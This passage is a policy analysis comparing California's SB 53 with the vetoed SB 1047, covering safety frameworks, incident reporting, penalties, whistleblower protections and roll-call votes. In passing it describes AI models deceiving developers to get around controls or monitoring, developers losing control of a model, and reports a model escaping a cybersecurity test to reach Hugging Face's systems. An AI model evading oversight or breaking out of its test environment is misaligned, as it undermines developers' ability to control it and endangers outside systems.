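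The environmental cases most resemble AI in who gets hurt. A household in Massachusetts can't easily change its water supplier, so lost sales can hardly explain why the suppliers improved. Embarrassment, complaints and fear of regulators are more likely explanations. The Indian paper mills are even more similar to AI, because their pollution harmed neighbours rather than buyers of paper. If disclosure makes AI developers safer, it will probably do so through similar pressure. The mills' experience also suggests that this pressure will be strongest on the worst performers and will depend on whether the people affected have the means to complain.

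Even these cases differ from frontier AI, because outsiders can measure water contaminants and mill waste every year, while catastrophes are too rare to be a good measure of performance. When Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, compared death rates across the nation's hospitals, it could identify only 3 per cent as clearly better or worse than the rest, because each hospital had too few deaths. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, so they can report only their procedures, test results and near misses. None of the older studies measured whether publishing those makes a rare disaster less likely.

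## What SB 1047 required and what SB 53 requires

SB 53 kept much of SB 1047. Both bills cover developers of models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and both provide for published safety plans, incident reports to the state and whistleblower protection. They differ most in what counts as breaking the law. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue a developer for inadequate precautions. Under SB 53, the attorney general can't sue a large developer for having a poor plan, but can sue it for failing to publish or follow a plan, failing to report an incident or making a misleading statement about its risks.

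### The two texts side by side

The table compares the final text of SB 1047 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) with the enacted text of SB 53 in the AGORA database. SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

| Clause | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
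|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or fine-tuned from such a model at a cost above $10 million; operators of large computing clusters | "Frontier developers", who train models with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties for "large" ones, with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | A protocol whose protections "would successfully comply with the developer's duty to take reasonable care" | Large developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework |
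| Duty of care | "Take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against critical harm | None, though the findings mention "frontier developers taking due care" |
| Shutdown ability | "Implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training starts | None |
| Bar on release | No commercial or public release "if there is an unreasonable risk" of critical harm | None |
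| Audits | Developers "shall annually retain a third-party auditor" from 2026 | None; the framework describes any use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general "within 72 hours" | To the Office of Emergency Services "within 15 days"; to a suitable authority "within 24 hours" if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Public reports | Redacted safety protocol and redacted audit report | Framework, plus a transparency report for each new frontier model |
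| False statements | Banned if they concern the protocol and violate "any other provision of state law" | No "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or compliance, unless made in good faith and reasonable |
| Penalties | Up to 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, then 30 per cent, for violations that cause harm or imminent danger; also injunctions and damages | Up to $1 million "per violation", for large developers only |
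| Regulator's powers | A state agency sets computing thresholds and audit rules, which a nine-member Board of Frontier Models must approve | The Department of Technology recommends new definitions to the legislature |

SB 1047's central requirement was a duty to take reasonable care. Courts apply this standard in negligence cases, and it depends on what a sensible developer would have done. The bill required judges to consider how good the developer's safety plan was, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the plans of developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer couldn't be sure in advance that its plan was good enough, even if it was the best in the industry.

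Under SB 1047's bar on release, developers would have judged the risk themselves and no agency would have approved models, so it was not a licensing scheme. But a developer that misjudged the risk would have broken the law by releasing the model, even if no one was ever hurt, and the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. A free-market critic has good reason to call that a precautionary rule, though it is milder than a licence. The bar also covered most internal use of the model, apart from training and evaluation.

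The shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's control, so it did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. The duty of care did extend to modified copies, which helps explain why supporters of open models opposed the bill. SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to record the identity and payment details of any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut that customer's model down. SB 53 places no such requirements on these companies.

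SB 53 is stronger than SB 1047 on false statements because its ban does not depend on other laws. SB 1047 banned misleading statements about a safety plan only where they already violated other state law, so it added little to California's existing deception law.

### SB 53's duties in order

A large frontier developer must have a frontier AI framework that covers ten subjects. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests for them, what safeguards it applies as a result, and how it reviews those tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The other subjects are outside assessors, industry standards, security for unreleased model weights, incident response, internal governance, updates to the framework, and risks from the developer's own use of its models. The developer must review the framework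 every year, and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

The developer must then follow the framework, whatever commitments it contains. A developer that tests its models for a week and one that tests them for six months can both comply with the law.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, or earlier. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must include basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

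Some risks arise before release because developers often use new models internally first. Large developers must therefore send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they inform the agency in writing that they have chosen "another reasonable schedule."

All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the agency. SB 53 lists four kinds:

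- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

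Only the deception clause covers incidents in which nobody has yet been harmed. The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the agency, but the agency doesn't have to review those reports.

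Finally, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks.

SB 53 requires frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less to publish a short transparency report, report incidents and tell the truth, but its civil penalties apply only to large developers.

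Two smaller provisions of SB 53 are relevant to the complaint about multiplying rules. The law overrides any rule on frontier developers' catastrophic risks that a California city or county adopted after the start of 2025. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's, if the federal rule is at least as strict. Neither provision exempts a company from a different law in New York.

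### How well the disclosure-only label fits

The label fits SB 53 well for release decisions. A large developer could find that its new model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, release the model anyway and still comply with SB 53, if its framework allowed the release and its transparency report summarised the finding.

SB 53 probably goes further than a pure disclosure law, under which a developer could comply by stating that it does nothing. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risk, so a developer without any protocols would have no framework to publish. The need to have protocols is a duty of conduct, although a very light one for companies that wrote safety policies years ago.

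The duty to comply with the framework is a bigger departure from deception law, which punishes companies for misleading people. A developer that openly announces on release day that it ignored part of its framework has misled nobody about what it did, but it has still violated SB 53. The duty turns a voluntary promise into something like a contract that only the state can enforce. A critic who accepts the anti-fraud argument should support the ban on false statements, but can consistently reject the duty to comply.

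A defender could reply that a published framework is a continuing claim about how the company behaves, so breaking it amounts to deception. That is persuasive when the company breaks its framework secretly but much less so when it admits doing so, though SB 53 treats both as violations.

The consumer-information argument also has a gap, because buyers and investors will learn little from the incident reports and internal-use summaries. These go to the Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. The office must produce an annual report on incidents from January 2027, but it can include only anonymised and aggregated information. So few companies train frontier models that the office may have to leave out most of the useful detail to keep them anonymous.

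Secrecy is sensible here, because a detailed account of how a model helped someone build a weapon could help the next person do it. But secrecy also means that this part of SB 53 needs a different defence. The argument for it, as for the accident reports that airlines file with regulators, is that the state has to respond to emergencies and learn from them. Some free-market critics may accept that argument, but they would be accepting government as a safety monitor.

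SB 53 is a disclosure law that also makes companies' promises enforceable and sets up a confidential reporting system. The label "disclosure-only" is fair in the sense that the state doesn't set the safety standard, but it can mislead because a company can't satisfy the law merely by publishing things.

### A worked example: the skipped test

Suppose a developer with annual revenue just above $500 million promises in its framework to run a test called BioCheck before releasing any new frontier model. The test takes two weeks and measures how much the model helps a novice make a dangerous virus. After a rival announces a launch, the developer releases its own model without running the test.

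A developer that doesn't follow its own framework violates section 22757.12(a) of SB 53. The penalty clause expressly covers a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The attorney general doesn't have to show that the model was dangerous or that anyone relied on the developer's promise. Whether the developer has violated any other provision depends on what it wrote and when.

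| What the developer does | Result under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Skips BioCheck and admits it in the transparency report | Violates the duty to comply |
| Skips BioCheck and states that it followed its framework | Violates the duty to comply and the ban on false statements |
| Skips BioCheck, but its managers reasonably believe that staff ran it and say so | Violates the duty to comply; the good-faith exception protects the statement |
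| Removes BioCheck from its framework, publishes the change and its reasons, then releases the model | No violation |
| Had promised only "appropriate testing" | Probably no violation that anyone could prove |

The last two rows show how much room SB 53 leaves a developer that drops its promise openly or keeps it vague.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, although SB 53 leaves intact any rights that customers, rivals and injured people have under other laws. SB 53 doesn't give the attorney general power to seek an order that the developer run BioCheck or withdraw the model, but the attorney general might be able to get one under California's Unfair Competition Law.

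The attorney general would also have to find out that the developer had skipped the test. A skipped test is not a critical safety incident, so the developer need not report it as one. An outsider might notice that the transparency report contains no BioCheck results, or an employee might report the omission. Investigating takes staff, and the state's Department of Justice told legislators it would need about $2 million a year and eight positions, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). That estimate seems to assume that the department would also handle incident reports, a job that later went to the Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for the Assembly's floor vote, put the cost of enforcement alone at a minimum in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars if the department hired staff.

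The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the $500 million revenue threshold. A company at the threshold takes in $1 million every 17 and a half hours, and one with revenue of $10 billion does so every 53 minutes.

Whether such a penalty deters a developer depends on what the developer gains by skipping the test. If the new model would add 10 per cent to the developer's revenue, or $50 million a year, a two-week delay would cost about $1.9 million in sales. That is nearly twice the maximum penalty for one violation, so the fine alone wouldn't make the developer wait, even if it were certain to be fined. If the developer also lied about the test, it could face two penalties, which together would roughly equal the lost sales. SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations, and a court might find more than two. But for a large company, bad publicity and losing customers' trust are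 probably stronger deterrents than the fine.

SB 1047's penalties would have been far higher than SB 53's. For a model above the bill's $100 million cost threshold, the maximum fine for a first violation would have exceeded $10 million. But the attorney general could have sought these fines only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, and otherwise could have sought an injunction. SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because a large developer can owe a fine for breaking its promise even if nothing goes wrong.

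### How the bill changed between July and September 2025

SB 53 was strictest in mid-July. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, records that Wiener had agreed to add independent audits, graded penalties and a duty to report when a model first crossed one of the developer's danger thresholds. He had also agreed to exempt companies with revenue of $100 million or less. Most of these changes were gone by 11 September, when the committee considered the bill again. The committee wrote in its second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), that Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

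The biggest loss was the requirement that, from 2030, an outside auditor check every year whether a developer had substantially complied with its safety plan, and whether any part of the plan was too unclear to tell. The second check would have addressed the vagueness that makes a promise of "appropriate testing" unenforceable. People who commented on the California working group's draft report had objected that AI auditing lacked agreed standards and that auditors struggled to get access to models. The 2030 start date was meant to give the industry time to mature, but the legislature removed the clause anyway. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that the removal came before the main rewrite of 5 September. In July the committee had compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams, but the enacted law permits it.

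Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million addressed the Chamber of Progress's July complaint that paperwork would burden start-ups and smaller companies. But it moved the bill further from what the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wanted, which was to select models by risk regardless of the developer's size. They pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a powerful model with modest resources. The July text had entirely exempted frontier developers below the $100 million threshold, but the September text gave them basic duties.

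The July bill let the attorney general redefine by regulation which developers it covered. The Chamber of Commerce coalition objected to giving "unfettered or unchecked authority" to an office without technical expertise. Wiener replaced that power with an annual report from the Department of Technology, so only the legislature can change the definitions. This met the objection almost completely, but the law will adapt slowly if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power.

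The legislature's analysts describe the change in penalties as a cut from $10 million to $1 million, but that description is accurate only for the worst violations.

| Type of violation | Maximum in July | Maximum as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing and not dangerous, such as a late report | $10,000, with 30 days to fix a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowing but not dangerous, or dangerous but unknowing | $100,000 | $1 million |
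| Knowing and dangerous, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

The enacted penalty must depend on the severity of the violation, so a court is unlikely to impose $1 million for a late document. But the change removed the small caps and the grace period that protected companies from fines for minor mistakes. The Chamber of Commerce coalition had asked for a 60-day period to correct violations and did not get one. In September it complained that a "paperwork error" could cost $1 million.

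The good-faith exception partly met another of the coalition's requests, which was to limit the ban on false statements to intentional or, at most, reckless ones. The exception covers only statements that are both sincere and reasonable, so a developer that carelessly publishes a false safety claim can still face a penalty.

Other changes reduced what developers must reveal. The July text required a safety plan "in specific detail", including cybersecurity practices, which the coalition compared to a bank posting the location of its security cameras online. The enacted text requires developers to describe only how they approach each subject. The July bill would also have required developers to publish assessments of internal use on their websites, but under the enacted text they send confidential summaries to the state instead.

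The legislature also narrowed the definition of an incident after the coalition called its triggers vague. The July version of the bill required developers to report any theft of a model's weights. Under the enacted law, developers must report a theft to California only if someone is harmed, even if a foreign government stole the weights of a frontier model. This change is hard to defend on safety grounds, because the state would want to know about the theft before anyone used the stolen model.

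The July text required developers to "write, implement" and publish a safety plan, and one of Wiener's September changes made the bill stricter by adding "comply with". A court might have read "implement" to mean much the same thing, but the enacted wording leaves little doubt that breaking the plan is itself a violation. That wording and the lower level of detail together give a developer's lawyers a good reason to replace a promise like the BioCheck one with a more general one.

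## Whistleblower protection

SB 53 requires no audit, so a skipped BioCheck test or a false safety claim will probably come to light only if an employee reports it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* therefore treats the whistleblower provisions as a way to enforce the law's disclosure rules.

### The OpenAI exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and policy at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost hope that the company would handle advanced AI responsibly. He described what followed in *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. His exit papers included a secret promise not to disparage OpenAI, backed by a threat to take away equity he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026)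 puts the equity's value at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo refused to sign, which left him free to talk about the clause. After an outcry in the press, OpenAI changed its exit papers and let him keep the equity.

A free-market reader could point out that bad publicity ended the practice without any new law, but that publicity depended on one person's willingness to lose a fortune. The clause could not hurt the company's reputation while it stayed secret, and William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that people who signed could not tell anyone they had signed.

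In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them did not yet involve breaking the law. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, says the dispute over the exit agreements helped build support for stronger legal protection, including a federal bill.

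The dispute also led Kokotajlo to work with Dean Ball, a policy writer known for criticising SB 1047. Later in 2024 they made four proposals in *Time* magazine. Three concerned disclosure, and the fourth was whistleblower protection similar to SB 1047's. Ball said on the podcast that rules often worsen the problem they are meant to fix, but he wanted to keep this part of the vetoed bill.

### Who may report what, and to whom

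California already had a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.*, the California Supreme Court applied it to a nightclub employee whose boss fired her after she complained about unpaid wages. The table compares this law with SB 53 and SB 1047's whistleblower clause, using summaries from LegiPlex, a legislation tracker, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

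| | General law | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Any employee in any industry | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members | Employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" |
| What they may report | A violation of law | A violation of certain of the bill's rules, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A violation of SB 53's disclosure rules, or a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk |
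| To whom | A government or law enforcement agency, a public body holding an inquiry, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate or fix the problem | The attorney general or the Labor Commissioner | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem |

All three require only reasonable cause to believe the report, so an employee who turns out to be wrong can still have protection.

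If a developer skips BioCheck, a test it promised to run, it violates SB 53, and section 1102.5, the general whistleblower law, protects any employee who reports this to a government agency. SB 53 mainly adds protection for reports of dangers that break no law, but only when they come from "covered employees", who are responsible for safety. Suppose the developer runs BioCheck, but a member of its safety team believes the test is too weak to catch a dangerous model. SB 53 protects her warning if the danger is catastrophic, but not the same warning from an engineer with no responsibility for safety. A contractor who runs BioCheck for the developer has no protection for either kind of report, unless a court decides that the contractor is really an employee.

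The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court would have wide latitude to decide which employees SB 53 covers. A narrow reading might include only safety team members who work on catastrophic risk. A broad one might include everyone in information security, because the employment part of the law counts a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident if it causes loss of property.

Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says the list of recipients is also unclear. It questions whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority" and whether "attorney general" means California's or the nation's. The first doubt is reasonable, but the second matters little because SB 53 lets employees use the state attorney general's hotline, and the US attorney general is a federal authority anyway.

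### Contracts, the internal channel and remedies

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer of any size to make or enforce a contract or policy that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. OpenAI's 2024 agreement would have been unlawful under this rule to the extent that it stopped a covered employee from making such a report to the attorney general. But SB 53 doesn't protect statements to the press or the public, so it would not have freed Kokotajlo to criticise the company publicly, as he wanted to.

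Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The developer must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share all reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone the report accuses. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but SB 53 bans retaliation only if the employee also had reasonable cause for the belief behind the report. Anonymity may not help much, because few people may qualify to use the channel and SB 53 does not forbid a company from working out who wrote a report.

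An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The developer must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. This matters because motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections, she denied the reason it gave, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Her concerns included child safety, which is outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

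A court can issue a temporary order while the case continues and can make a losing developer pay the employee's legal fees. Lawyers disagree about whether the employee can also get damages. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) says only injunctions and legal fees are available, but the Institute for Law & AI expects damages too. SB 53 doesn't mention damages, though it preserves remedies under other laws. The uncertainty therefore matters most to an employee who reported a danger rather than a violation.

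The state's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliation. SB 53's $1 million penalty does not cover retaliation, so a large developer could owe the state up to a hundred times more for lying about BioCheck than for firing the person who exposed the lie.

### The free-market case for and against

Whistleblower protection has some appeal for free-market critics. It helps keep developers honest without requiring the state to place inspectors inside companies or set standards for their tests. The contracts it overrides are also unusual, because an agreement to conceal a false safety claim can harm customers, investors and bystanders who never signed it. Few libertarians think freedom of contract includes a right to help deceive other people.

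The case against whistleblower protection also starts from freedom of contract. AI researchers are well-paid adults, and a libertarian would normally expect courts to enforce a contract in which a researcher accepts shares in return for silence. Companies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as keeping their methods from rivals. California employers can normally dismiss people without giving a reason, but under SB 53 a developer may have to justify a dismissal in court.

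The anti-fraud argument supports protecting an employee who reports a false statement or a broken promise, but California's general whistleblower law already covered such reports once SB 53 made that conduct illegal. The argument doesn't support SB 53's main addition, which protects an employee who reports a danger that the company has neither hidden nor lied about. That protection needs a public safety argument. A critic could therefore consistently accept the general law and reject SB 53's added protection.

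### The layoff-shield objection

Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, made the most detailed free-market criticism of these provisions in *More on SB 53* (2025), a post on his newsletter Out of Control. He argued that an employee facing dismissal could file a whistleblower claim, obtain an injunction "with hardly any evidence", and block the dismissal for months, which would put pressure on the company to settle even a weak claim. He admitted that he was not a labour lawyer, and he did not want to abolish the provisions.

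Under the enacted text, a court must grant "appropriate" injunctive relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The order stays in force during an appeal, and a temporary order can last until a court or agency decides the case.

But Chilson overstated how easily an employee could get an injunction. He blamed the low standard partly on vague terms such as "loss of control". Those terms describe the danger being reported, while an injunction requires some evidence that the company retaliated against an employee for a protected report. Someone who files a report only after being fired has no such evidence. SB 53 also lets a developer discipline or dismiss an employee for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's general law already provided injunctions and a similar burden of proof. Any protection from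 layoffs that these rules create would therefore already cover every Californian who reports lawbreaking at work, and Chilson gave no example of anyone abusing it.

His objection still holds in a narrower form. A covered employee who expects layoffs could submit a report first, and the exception for unrelated conduct may not help the company, because a layoff is not a response to anyone's conduct.

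Chilson proposed four fixes:

- require initial evidence of a link between the report and the dismissal;
- limit emergency orders to matters such as pay and reinstatement;
- make employees post a bond or risk paying the company's legal fees, to deter claims made in bad faith;
- allow a fast appeal.

The first would mostly spell out what the law already implies. A fast appeal would address his complaint about long freezes with little harm to honest employees. The third is harder to justify, since the risk of having to pay a large company's legal fees would deter honest employees as well as dishonest ones.

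His other objection was to the quarterly reports to officers and directors. He predicted that lawyers would use them in other lawsuits to show that a company's board knew of a problem and did nothing, and that companies would respond by treating the reports as a formality. The enacted law requires these reports and doesn't say whether they stay confidential in a lawsuit. He wanted the law to preserve lawyer–client privilege, shield the summaries from outside litigants, and send reports to a board committee, with only important ones going further. The enacted text includes none of this. The committee seems a sensible idea, but a complete shield would deprive shareholders who sue negligent directors of useful evidence. These shareholders are private enforcers, whom free-market writers often prefer to regulators.

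### Is the protection too thin?

Other critics thought SB 53 protected too few people. When the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed the bill in April 2025, it contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. The state Senate passed it unanimously in May. On 2 September the bill still covered contractors as well as employees, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The amendments of 5 September removed contractors and limited the new protections to employees with safety responsibilities.

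Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a youth-led AI policy group that co-sponsored the bill, explained the change to Winshell, writing for the San Francisco Public Press. AI companies feared that insiders would reveal trade secrets or embarrass them in public, and Gandhi thought protecting more people would increase the risk of unfair claims. Wiener said he could not remember the details. Two groups that had supported earlier drafts, the Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, told Winshell they regretted the result.

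The loss of protection for contractors is a serious weakness, because frontier developers often hire them to attack a model in search of flaws or to evaluate its dangers. Ganz and Koch add in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that outside evaluation organisations lost their protection too, so a developer can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop them from warning a regulator. The need to protect trade secrets doesn't fully explain the exclusion, since reporting them to the attorney general doesn't make them public.

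SB 53 lets covered employees report a danger before anyone is hurt. Winshell's claim that it protects almost no one before harm occurs misreads the law. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do involve actual harm, but SB 53 uses those incidents to define which employees it covers, not what they may report.

The high threshold for such reports is a better target for criticism. The Institute for Law & AI observes that a danger to 49 people would not qualify, nor would several smaller incidents that together killed hundreds. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If an employee had foreseen this but could point to no violation of law, SB 53 would have protected their report only if they had reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe on the scale the law defines. New York's general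 whistleblower law has no such threshold.

No one appears to have publicly invoked SB 53's protections in the law's first eleven months. This is only weak evidence that employees aren't using them, because reports to the state are exempt from public records law and internal reports stay inside the company. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of whistleblower reports. Employees may doubt that reporting is worthwhile. In a survey by Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, no respondent from a frontier lab was confident that the government would understand and act on their concerns, although people who answer such a survey may be unusually worried.

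### The federal bill

Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley joined him, along with Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Another Democrat signed on later. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu would lead a companion bill in the House.

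The bill is considerably broader than SB 53. It covers current and former employees and contractors of almost any company, not just frontier developers. They could report violations of federal law involving AI, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. Whistleblowers could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or people inside the company.

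Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if it made no final decision within 180 days. A worker who won would get the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. No contract could waive these rights, and an agreement to go to arbitration first would not be binding. A critic who dislikes interference with private contracts has more to object to in this bill than in SB 53, yet its lead sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, is a conservative Republican. His office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* justifies the bill by citing restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements that discourage employees from going to the government.

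The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee, where only one of the 23 members had signed on, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. None of these proposals had become law when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed them in August 2026.

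## How legislators voted

California's votes on frontier AI bills are the most useful, because many of the same people voted on SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. If legislators with free-market views dislike conduct rules but can accept disclosure, more Republicans should have voted for SB 53 than for SB 1047. A few more did in the Assembly, the lower house, but there is little sign of a change in the Senate.

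### The California roll calls

Each bill had three floor votes. The Senate passed it, the Assembly amended and passed it, and the Senate then voted on whether to accept the Assembly's changes. A bill needs 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate, a majority of all seats in each house, so not voting has the same effect on the result as voting no.

The SB 1047 vote totals come from the bill history on FastDemocracy, a legislative tracker (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024), and from LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). The SB 53 totals come from the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2025), the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

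| Bill and stage | Ayes | Noes | Not voting | Democratic ayes | Republican ayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, Senate, 21 May 2024 | 32 | 1 | 7 | Totals only | Totals only |
| SB 1047, Assembly, 28 August 2024 | 48 | 16 | 15 | 46 of 62 (74%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| SB 1047, Senate, 29 August 2024 | 30 | 9 | 1 | 29 of 31 (94%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| SB 53, Senate, 28 May 2025 | 37 | 0 | 3 | 27 of 30 (90%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
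| SB 53, Assembly, 12 September 2025 | 59 | 7 | 14 | 55 of 60 (92%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| SB 53, Senate, 13 September 2025 | 29 | 8 | 3 | 27 to 29 of 30 | 0 to 2 of 10 |

The Senate's summary gives the total for the last of these votes but no names, so the ranges in the bottom row assume that all eight noes were Republicans. That is very likely, because no Democrat had voted against the bill at any earlier floor stage.

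Two provisional Assembly counts for SB 53, 45–7 and 57–7, still circulate. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses printed the first before a full roll call was available. Assembly members can add their votes after the initial count, and the count rose to 59–7.

### Why the unanimous vote counts for little

All ten Republican senators voted for the bill in May, when it passed 37–0. At that point, the bill contained only whistleblower protections and the plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Wiener added the disclosure duties in July, so the May vote doesn't show whether Republicans accept them.

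The May bill was also uncontroversial. The first Senate committee to consider it had received no letters of opposition, according to the committee analysis that CalMatters reproduces. The Judiciary Committee then approved it 13–0 and recommended it for the consent calendar, a list of bills expected to pass without debate. Republicans Roger Niello and Suzette Valladares voted for it.

The vote is better evidence about whistleblower protection, which then covered more workers than it does in the enacted law. Even so, it proves little about free-market belief, because the same ten Republicans were also voting for a state-owned cloud computing service. A principled opponent of state enterprise would have found that hard to support, although the bill only set up a consortium to design the service, and even that required a separate appropriation.

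SB 1047 also passed the Senate easily the first time. Only one senator voted against it in May 2024, when it already contained the conduct rules that free-market groups were about to denounce. In a committee vote five days earlier, five Democrats voted aye and the two Republicans, Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto, did not vote (Open States, *Vote on SB 1047*, 2024). By late August the noes in the Senate had grown from one to nine, even though Wiener had softened the bill. A first Senate vote is evidently a poor guide to what senators think of an AI bill once lobbyists and the press have taken an interest.

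### The senators who switched

SB 53 also went from no opposition in May to eight noes in September. Only three senators had missed the May vote, so at least five of the eight voted for the whistleblower bill and then against the disclosure law. Probably all eight did, since the three absentees, Sabrina Cervantes, Monique Limón and Eloise Reyes, were all Democrats. Open States lists ten Republican senators in 2025, so at least eight of the ten probably ended up opposed.

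SB 53 may have lost its Republican support because of its new disclosure duties, which would count against the view that disclosure is the part of AI regulation free-market critics can accept. But the duties may not be the whole explanation, because SB 1047 also lost support between its two Senate votes without becoming stricter.

The Senate's other votes that weekend suggest that SB 53 had become an ordinary partisan bill. Senators split by the same 29–8 margin on public financing of election campaigns, name and gender changes on official records, Bay Area transit funding, workers' rights notices and electricity use. Another AI bill, SB 11, passed its final Senate vote 37–0, so Republicans hadn't turned against AI legislation in general. A third, SB 7, on automated decisions in employment, passed 28–9, so SB 53 drew about as much opposition as a conventional workplace regulation.

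Judging by the Senate votes alone, dropping the conduct rules made no measurable difference to Republican support. One of nine Republicans, Scott Wilk, voted for the final version of SB 1047, and between zero and two of ten voted for the final version of SB 53.

### The Assembly's four Republican ayes

Four Republicans in the Assembly voted for SB 53: Diane Dixon, Jeff Gonzalez, Natasha Johnson and Kate Sanchez. Seven voted no: Carl DeMaio, Stan Ellis, Heather Hadwick, Josh Hoover, Alexandra Macedo, David Tangipa and Greg Wallis. The other nine didn't vote.

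The two Republicans who had voted for SB 1047 were Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron. The share of Republicans voting in favour rose from 12 to 20 per cent, but the numbers are too small for the rise to mean much. If two of the four had voted differently, the share would have fallen to 10 per cent.

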